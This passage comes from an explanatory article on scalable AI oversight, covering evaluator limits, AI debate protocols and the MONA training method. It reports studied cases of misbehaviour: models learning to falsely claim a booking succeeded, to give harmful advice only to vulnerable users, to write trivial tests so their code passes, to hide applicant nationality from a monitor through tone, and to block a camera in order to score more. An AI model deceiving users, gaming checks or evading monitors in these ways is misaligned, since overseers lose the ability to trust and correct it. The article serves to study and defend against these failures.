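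The programming result has a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain this model. Most of the descriptions were complete, so this result is probably less affected than the others. However, its reward used no human ratings and only approximated what evaluators tend to check.

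### Short deadlines and small models

Evaluators had the evidence they needed, but nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. People without a deadline had answered the same questions well enough to produce the answer key, so the errors were hard to catch quickly but far from impossible for humans to understand. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain if people had half an hour.

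A wrong answer about a passage also gives the model no influence. The experiment supports one step in Christiano's argument, that optimising for approval can favour whatever evaluators miss. It shows errors passing human review, but does not directly test whether a system would find a plan that gains influence, or whether people would miss it.

Evidence from newer models is limited and mostly concerns other behaviour. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines "faking", in which a model seems to comply with a harmful request but gives a subtly wrong answer. It compared six publicly available checkpoints and found no significant difference between models trained on preferences and models trained only on examples. Six checkpoints are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and faking an answer to a harmful request is quite different from defending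 a wrong answer about a story. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) that many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in AI aren't yet a sound basis for critical safety decisions.

### Users who reward bad advice

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. Carroll had studied that case in an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

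The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles the hidden CUDA error in Lang and colleagues' example. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

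Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried a version in which only 2 percent did. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. Giving everyone good advice would please 98 of every 100 users, but giving harmful advice to the two who like only that would please all 100. Anyone who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good advice.

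Standard tests often missed the change. Scores on measures of flattery and toxic language barely moved, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, they matched those of the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

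Williams and colleagues saw similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But their experiments involved no real users, and they chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to be rewarded. Paid evaluators are also harder to target individually, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share, such as a liking for agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

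### How persuasive current models are

The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were small, and newer ones are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

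Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

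The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This decline matters less for an evaluator, because their rating enters the training data within minutes.

The finding most relevant to evaluators is that participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned just as much from them. But unlike evaluators, these participants weren't given a text to check or paid to catch mistakes, and the AI had been instructed to persuade them. The researchers also didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so the study doesn't show whether the training made the models more persuasive.

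It does suggest why AI is persuasive. AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of claims fell to about 12 and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

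Developers could set similar limits on the arguments that evaluators read. Someone with three minutes has a better chance of checking three claims than thirty. But a shorter argument can leave out the fact that would reveal the mistake, and the evaluator would then have to find that fact in the passage without help.

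## Debate: two AI systems argue before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue over a question and a judge decides which is right. If one system's argument leaves out a fact that would reveal a mistake, the other can win by pointing out that fact. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions that people can't judge well alone.

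Each debater gives an answer, and then the two take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one who said the most useful true things, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. They can be copies of one network, which makes them equally capable. After training, developers can use a debater's first answer without holding a debate, because the debater should have learned to give answers that survive criticism.

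Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar often needs further lies to support the first one, and the opponent has to refute only one of them. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

### Narrowing a plan to one fact

Suppose a debater called Alice proposes the planner's design for a computing cluster, which includes a change to a long configuration file. The judge doesn't know what the change does. Bob, the other debater, says its real purpose is to let an outsider corrupt the benchmarks. Alice replies that it only lets a monitoring company read performance data. Bob points to a line that makes the company's account an "operator", and says operators can run any command on the cluster. Alice says operators can only read data. They now disagree about a single fact, which the judge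 can look up in the software's manual.

If the manual supports Bob, Alice loses, because her explanation of the change was false. The judge doesn't have to understand the rest of the file or know how someone would corrupt a benchmark. Over many such debates, Alice should learn to leave these changes out of her plans.

Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as a tree, with a branch for every possible reply. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but if both debaters always choose their best reply, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, in which an amateur can't judge a professional's move but can see who wins.

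The cluster example works only if Bob notices the line and the judge understands what running a command means. The file and the manual also have to be genuine because, as Irving and colleagues point out, debate is no use if debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal. A planner that could alter the manual as well as the benchmarks might win the debate, so developers would still need to prevent sensor tampering. Bob also has to care about winning. If both systems cared more about gaining influence than winning, they might both keep quiet about the change.

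The first experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and when those pixels were random it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to commit to one. This suggests that judges should make debaters commit to their claims early.

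### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with results from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that longer questions don't make it impossibly slow. By itself, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI proposes solutions for H to check, the two can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can win on question q if

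there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and a result of 1 means H sides with Alice. Longer debates can settle harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

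Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question the judge could not work through alone. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks her to count each half of the range separately. She correctly gives 41,538 for the lower half, so she has to claim 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split that count in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

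The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge gets the last check right. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result does show that a debate can, in principle, settle questions the judge could not settle alone.

A good opponent can reduce the number of checks a judge needs to make. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single AI and checks parts of its answer, such as whether a conference schedule satisfies randomly chosen requirements. Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one. Forty random checks, with repeats allowed, would find the problem about 87 percent of the time. But if the person wrongly marked a satisfied requirement as broken once in every hundred checks,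 a perfect schedule would pass all forty only 67 percent of the time. An opponent who knew which requirement was broken could name it, and the judge would need only one check.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong, but sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw and neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They credit Beth Barnes with describing it in 2020 and say it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

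Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but finding out which would take far more computation than either debater has, so her opponent, Bob, has to guess. If Alice divides the range he picks into ten, and then does the same once more, Bob has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the range that contains the factor all three times, so Alice nearly always wins with a false answer.

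*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes an earlier protocol that gives the debater with the correct answer a higher expected reward, even when its computing time is limited. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that under it, debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

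The new protocol lets Bob say that he is unsure. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gets a larger reward for being right if his probability was far off, and a penalty for being wrong.

In the factor example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false but that he doesn't know which. This makes each claim 90 percent likely to be true, although Alice's overall claim is certainly false. Suppose there is only one round, and the judge can find out whether the claim that Alice picks is true. If she says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

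0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If the number were prime, all ten claims would be true and Alice would gain 0.1 every time. So she now gains from an honest argument and gets nothing from an obfuscated one, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

This works less well when the conclusion depends on very many claims. If Alice had used 1,000 ranges, Bob could have falsely said that one of them contained a factor while giving each of her claims a 99.9 percent chance of being true. An honest Alice would then gain only 0.001, although Bob was completely wrong about her conclusion.

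The protocol therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A majority would still support it if a few studies were flawed, so the argument has ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. For the argument about 1,000 ranges, ρ is 1,000, so the conclusion could be wrong every time even if each claim has only a 0.1 percent chance of error.

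If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she divides a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that minimum is 1/256. With ρ = 10 and the same d, it is 1/10,000, so training would need many more debates to establish that honesty is rewarded. The July 2026 version corrected an error in the original paper's definition of stability.

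When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. This is safe, but it could seriously limit the protocol's use for judging plans. The claim that a plan gives no outsider control of the cluster depends on every step, much as the claim that a number is prime depends on every range. Alice would need a more stable argument, such as one based on many overlapping tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for code. Bob might not find a bug, but he could still question any part that Alice hadn't tested well.

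Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem's upper bound on the extra computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims this factor is about a billion, so q has to stay small. The theorem also guarantees only average payoffs over many questions, not a correct verdict on each one. A planner that searches millions of plans could therefore find one of the rare plans on which the debate fails.

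### Trials with human judges

Trials usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with 507 people. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

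| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, with answers combined by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| The same, with confident people's votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

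In the second row, 38 of 92 people answered correctly at first, and then 53 did. This group happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of the gain could have come from people guessing again. People were about 9 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but with groups this small the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that debate is much better than consultancy.

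The evidence that people applied what they had learned to related questions is weaker still. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit seemed to transfer, because this group's final accuracy was close to that of the main debate group. But the test gave no evidence of a gain (p = 1.0), and the uncertainty range for the group's final accuracy, 49 to 67 percent, includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

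Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, people were right 61.3 percent of the time after reading a debate, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. Developers could keep only these confident judgements, but they would lose nearly three-quarters of the total. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after. The voting results came from regrouping answers that Carro and colleagues had already collected, so they are not a separate trial.

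*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had tested debate on claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges included equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views, and most judged several claims. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The gain from debate was smaller than in Carro and colleagues' trial but was measured over 448 debates. The judges could also question the debaters, who could cite reference sources.

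Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. About half of that gap came from consultancy making judges less accurate. When a consultant wrongly contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, they kept it only 49 percent of the time. Hearing the other side argued may therefore help judges keep correct beliefs as well as fix mistaken ones. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

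Earlier trials gave mixed results, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. Short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions, but later studies found that debate worked better than consultancy when debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. There, a debater could help just by revealing the right passage. The advantage was less consistent when no text was hidden. It seems harder to help a judge who already has the evidence but doesn't understand it.

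### Doing better than trusting the AI

Consultancy is a rather easy method to beat, because developers wouldn't normally use an AI that was wrong half the time. If an AI is usually right, evaluators may do well just by trusting it, so an oversight method is useful only if it does better than that.

This problem affects sandwiching experiments, in which a model knows more than the people using it but less than the experts who can check the result. In one that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, people working with an unreliable assistant scored higher than either the people or the assistant alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the conversations. On the specialised exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

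Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant with the rest. Suppose someone knows 40 percent of the answers and the assistant gets 70 percent of the others right. Together they score

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%

A person and an assistant who combine their knowledge could easily outscore either one alone, even if nobody catches a mistake by the assistant. That advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person does. Combined knowledge doesn't explain the whole experiment, because people couldn't have relied on prior knowledge for the questions about long stories, and the number of messages made no clear difference on those questions.

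Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions and an AI assistant that was right 75 percent of the time on its own. Those who used only the assistant scored 69 percent. Those who also read an AI-written argument for each answer, a very short form of debate, scored 73 percent. The arguments may have helped a little, but these people still did no better than the assistant alone.

In the main experiment, 106 people spent several weeks checking GPT-4's answers about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. All could search online, and half also received research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its claims. The questions gave that half no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. In a debate, judges who are told where to look could still search mainly for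 reasons to agree with the AI.

### When the judge is a weaker AI

People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so developers will probably use AI judges too. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be chance, and from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Many of the models probably already knew the answers from training, so debate had more opportunity to mislead them than to teach them.

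Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason why some AI judges benefit from debate and others don't. A stronger model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved judgement in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more correct answers.

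In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges did much less checking once they had a critic's objection, which they treated as an opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

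Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The theory depends on disputes becoming narrower over several rounds, so these results support having a second opinion more than narrowing disputes in this way.

### Training debaters to win

Most of these trials used models that had not been trained to win debates. Training could make a critic better at finding mistakes, but it could also teach it to mislead the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human evaluator.

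Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to act as the critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

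Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, similar to how approval and correctness diverged in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was included, and accuracy held up.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

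The critic recovered about 45 percent of the difference between the first and last rows. It may be more useful that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

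The critic also needed a strict word limit. In early tests without one, its objections became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could stop a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers add a similar restriction.

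A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and exploited the judge more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues limited how much it could reason before answering. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, so it is hard to know which result to expect on a new task.

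### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

A judge who is right about almost every small step can still be misled by a dishonest debater. Suppose a judge is right about 99 steps in 100 but always wrong about the other one. If debates ended on random steps, the judge would nearly always be right. But a debater who knows about the weakness can steer the argument to that step every time.

According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic mistakes by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that a varied jury might help. If seven judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right about 71 percent of the time when they make mistakes independently, but only 60 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

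Carro and colleagues found some support for using varied juries. When seven AI judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Panels of only Claude Sonnet 4 judges became slightly less accurate after discussion, and judges in the minority on those panels gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The varied panels also had different personalities written into their instructions, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. The debaters defended fixed statements and couldn't search for questions that the whole jury would get wrong, which is what worried Voudouris and colleagues.

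### Honest arguments with another purpose

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win a correct verdict in several ways, with different true facts in a different order. It can therefore choose the way that also serves some other aim. In the cluster example, Alice could gain influence without saying anything false. She might show that her plan is safe by picking facts that also make the judge more willing to give AI systems access to other computers.

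Holland and colleagues study a simple version of this mathematically. In each round a debater reports a probability, and the protocol tolerates small errors. If the true value is 70 percent, a debater could report 70.1 to hint that the answer to some unrelated question is "yes", or 69.9 to hint "no". Each report conveys very little information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows with the square of the error, so a debater whose errors are half as large needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

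One proposed defense is to have the opponent look for small errors that point the same way over several rounds. This makes the hints harder to hide but gives the judge more work, and it covers only this way of hinting. The model measures how much information a debate contains, not whether a person would notice it or act on it. So it shows that a correct verdict doesn't rule out hidden influence, but it doesn't show that AI debaters influence people this way in practice.

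### Wider gaps in ability

Debate may become less reliable as AI systems get further ahead of their judges. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how often a weaker system can successfully oversee a stronger one in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured the difference in strength with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the available points.

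Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given difference in ratings, but that all four became less successful as the stronger system improved. The study considered nested oversight, in which each trusted system helps to oversee a slightly stronger one. Small steps should make each stage easier, but the chance that some stage fails grows with each one added. If each stage had an independent 90 percent chance of working, all five stages of a chain would work only about 59 percent of the time.

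Results from games may not apply to real plans. A game has clear rules and a known winner, but developers may never find out that the judge of a debate approved a plan with a hidden purpose.

### Plans the judge cannot understand

None of the trials described here asked people to judge a plan whose means they couldn't understand. Participants judged statements about science, technology and medicine, or answered exam and reading questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because people lacked specialist knowledge, and that answering them didn't require many steps of reasoning. The experiments with AI judges used harder problems, but each had a definite answer that the researchers could check.

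Irving and colleagues considered this problem by imagining a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, full of terms the judge has never seen. The debaters might narrow it down to whether one line follows from three others. A judge who didn't know the terms could still check the logic, just as one can see that Pim is green if all blorps are green and Pim is a blorp. They expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on judges to reason this way, and wanted experiments to test whether people could.

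They thought debate would be harder to judge when the arguments use unfamiliar concepts in ways nobody can reduce to fixed rules. Suppose a plan alters the SmartVault's camera through a property of transistors that no human knows about. Bob might be able to turn his objection into a prediction that the judge could test with a meter. If he can't, the judge has only his and Alice's conflicting claims to go on.

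Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting that a question can't be settled and showing why. Developers could then reject any plan that the debaters couldn't explain, although this would also exclude good plans that work in unfamiliar ways. The greater danger is that the judge finds Alice's simple but false explanation easier to believe than Bob's true one.

Irving and colleagues suggested learning about such cases from debates between human experts who have more time or knowledge than the judge. For example, two security specialists could argue about a configuration change before judges who don't know the software. In half the debates the change would contain a hidden weakness, and researchers could measure how often the judges approved it.

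## MONA: rewarding steps the overseer approves instead of final outcomes

Debate tries to help people understand what an AI system is doing. MONA is a training method for cases where they still don't understand. It stops the system from learning a preparatory step just because that step led to a high score later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", at Google DeepMind. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training ignores the rewards that later steps earn. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer judges how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, an AI model or a formula.

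MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high score that none of them would earn alone. Christiano's planner would be doing this if it first gained control of a camera and then falsified the picture.

### Two ways to credit a step

Suppose an AI takes steps numbered 1 to T, and step i earns an immediate reward r_i. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the AI to choose step i so as to maximise the expected value of

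r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

MONA trains it to maximise

r_i + A_i

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and A_i is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step helps with what comes next. MONA replaces all the later rewards with this estimate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover long plans because it reinforces any step that high rewards tend to follow, whether or not anyone knows why. A step that secretly sets up a false result therefore gets the same credit as one that sets up a real success.

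Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI has two steps to set up a computing cluster and report its speed. In step one, it can tune the network or change an obscure setting, and neither earns an immediate reward. Changing the setting disables a check on the benchmark results. In step two, the AI scores 7 for an honest report, but if the check is off, it can report a false speed and score 10. The overseer rates tuning the network 6. They can't see what changing the setting would achieve, so they rate it 1.

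| Step one | Immediate reward | Reward in step two | Approval | Credit under ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the network | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Change the setting | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary training reinforces changing the setting, whereas MONA reinforces tuning the network. The overseer withheld approval because they saw no good reason to change the setting, even though they didn't know that it disables a check.

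MONA does not fix step two. If the check were already off for some other reason, a false report would earn 10 immediately, so MONA would train the AI to exploit a missing check, though not to remove one.

The approval also has to come before the overseer knows the result. If the overseer waited for the benchmark and then gave the setting a 10 because the score was high, MONA would reward the outcome and have the same flaw as ordinary training. The overseer can ask the AI to explain the step, consult forecasters or spend months on research, but can't base the approval on what the step led to.

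### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an AI could earn a high score by cheating over several steps. In the main comparison, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. Two of the environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each.

In the programming environment, the model read a problem and wrote ten tests for it, then wrote a program and earned a reward for each test the program passed. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests only on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Writing easy tests therefore did not lower the rating, and it made the later reward easier to earn.

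After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It got less reward during training, but its programs did much better on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had also tried writing weak tests during training, but the easy reward that followed in step two did not count towards step one, so it didn't learn to prefer them.

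Gemini was already good at such problems, so to get this result the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve. They thought the instruction probably subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

The loan environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. It gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. The researchers had arranged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's income and expenses pointed to the correct decision only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary, so a model that obeyed the rule could average at most

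0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned of an "extremely low margin". When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The score lost under MONA, more than half of what was available, was only the part that depended on information the model was not supposed to use.

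The penalty may not have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and ordinary training still produced the same hidden signals. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. The result shows that ordinary training can produce signals a monitor misses, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

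The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a grid of 16 squares. The AI gains 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box falling in, so the AI should score only once. But the AI can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, the AI loses only 0.2 points for them and gains a whole point for the second box. With ordinary training, the AI learned to block the camera, whereas with MONA it learned to push in only one box.

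The game was small enough for the researchers to test variations of the method. When training counted rewards several steps ahead, the AI became better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the AI had to look further ahead to do the task at all, though some settings gave good results without cheating even when the approval was very noisy. Another test started with an AI that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop, so MONA doesn't work merely by keeping the AI from discovering the trick.

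None of the three environments used human overseers. In the camera game, the approval came from a formula that encoded the intended behaviour. The experiments show that MONA can prevent these tricks when the approval is reasonably good, but they don't test how good people's approval would be on a difficult task.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which take the action that a person would rate most highly after thinking about it for a long time, even if another action would have better consequences. He expected mistakes to do less harm with such agents. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would probably get an agent that worked carelessly, rather than one that pursued the wrong goal with great skill.

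*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, describes a similar choice between supervising outcomes and supervising process. It gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. An AI business adviser could likewise learn from decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, instead of from the profits that follow. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Holden Karnofsky also wrote about the idea later and said he got it mainly from Christiano.

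"Process supervision" can also mean, more narrowly, giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning instead of only on the final answer, as OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this may not prevent multi-step reward hacking. If later rewards still count towards earlier steps, the AI can learn to take steps that look good but set up a false result. This happened in the loan environment, where the monitor rated every summary.

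### Move 37

Under MONA, the overseer may also reject good steps whose value they can't see. The usual example comes from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer rating each move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

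The MONA paper replies that Go is unusual because its rules define exactly who has won, so a strange move that reliably leads to wins is a good move. But when the score can be wrong, a strange plan with a high score might be brilliant or might have fooled the people scoring it, and they may be unable to tell which.

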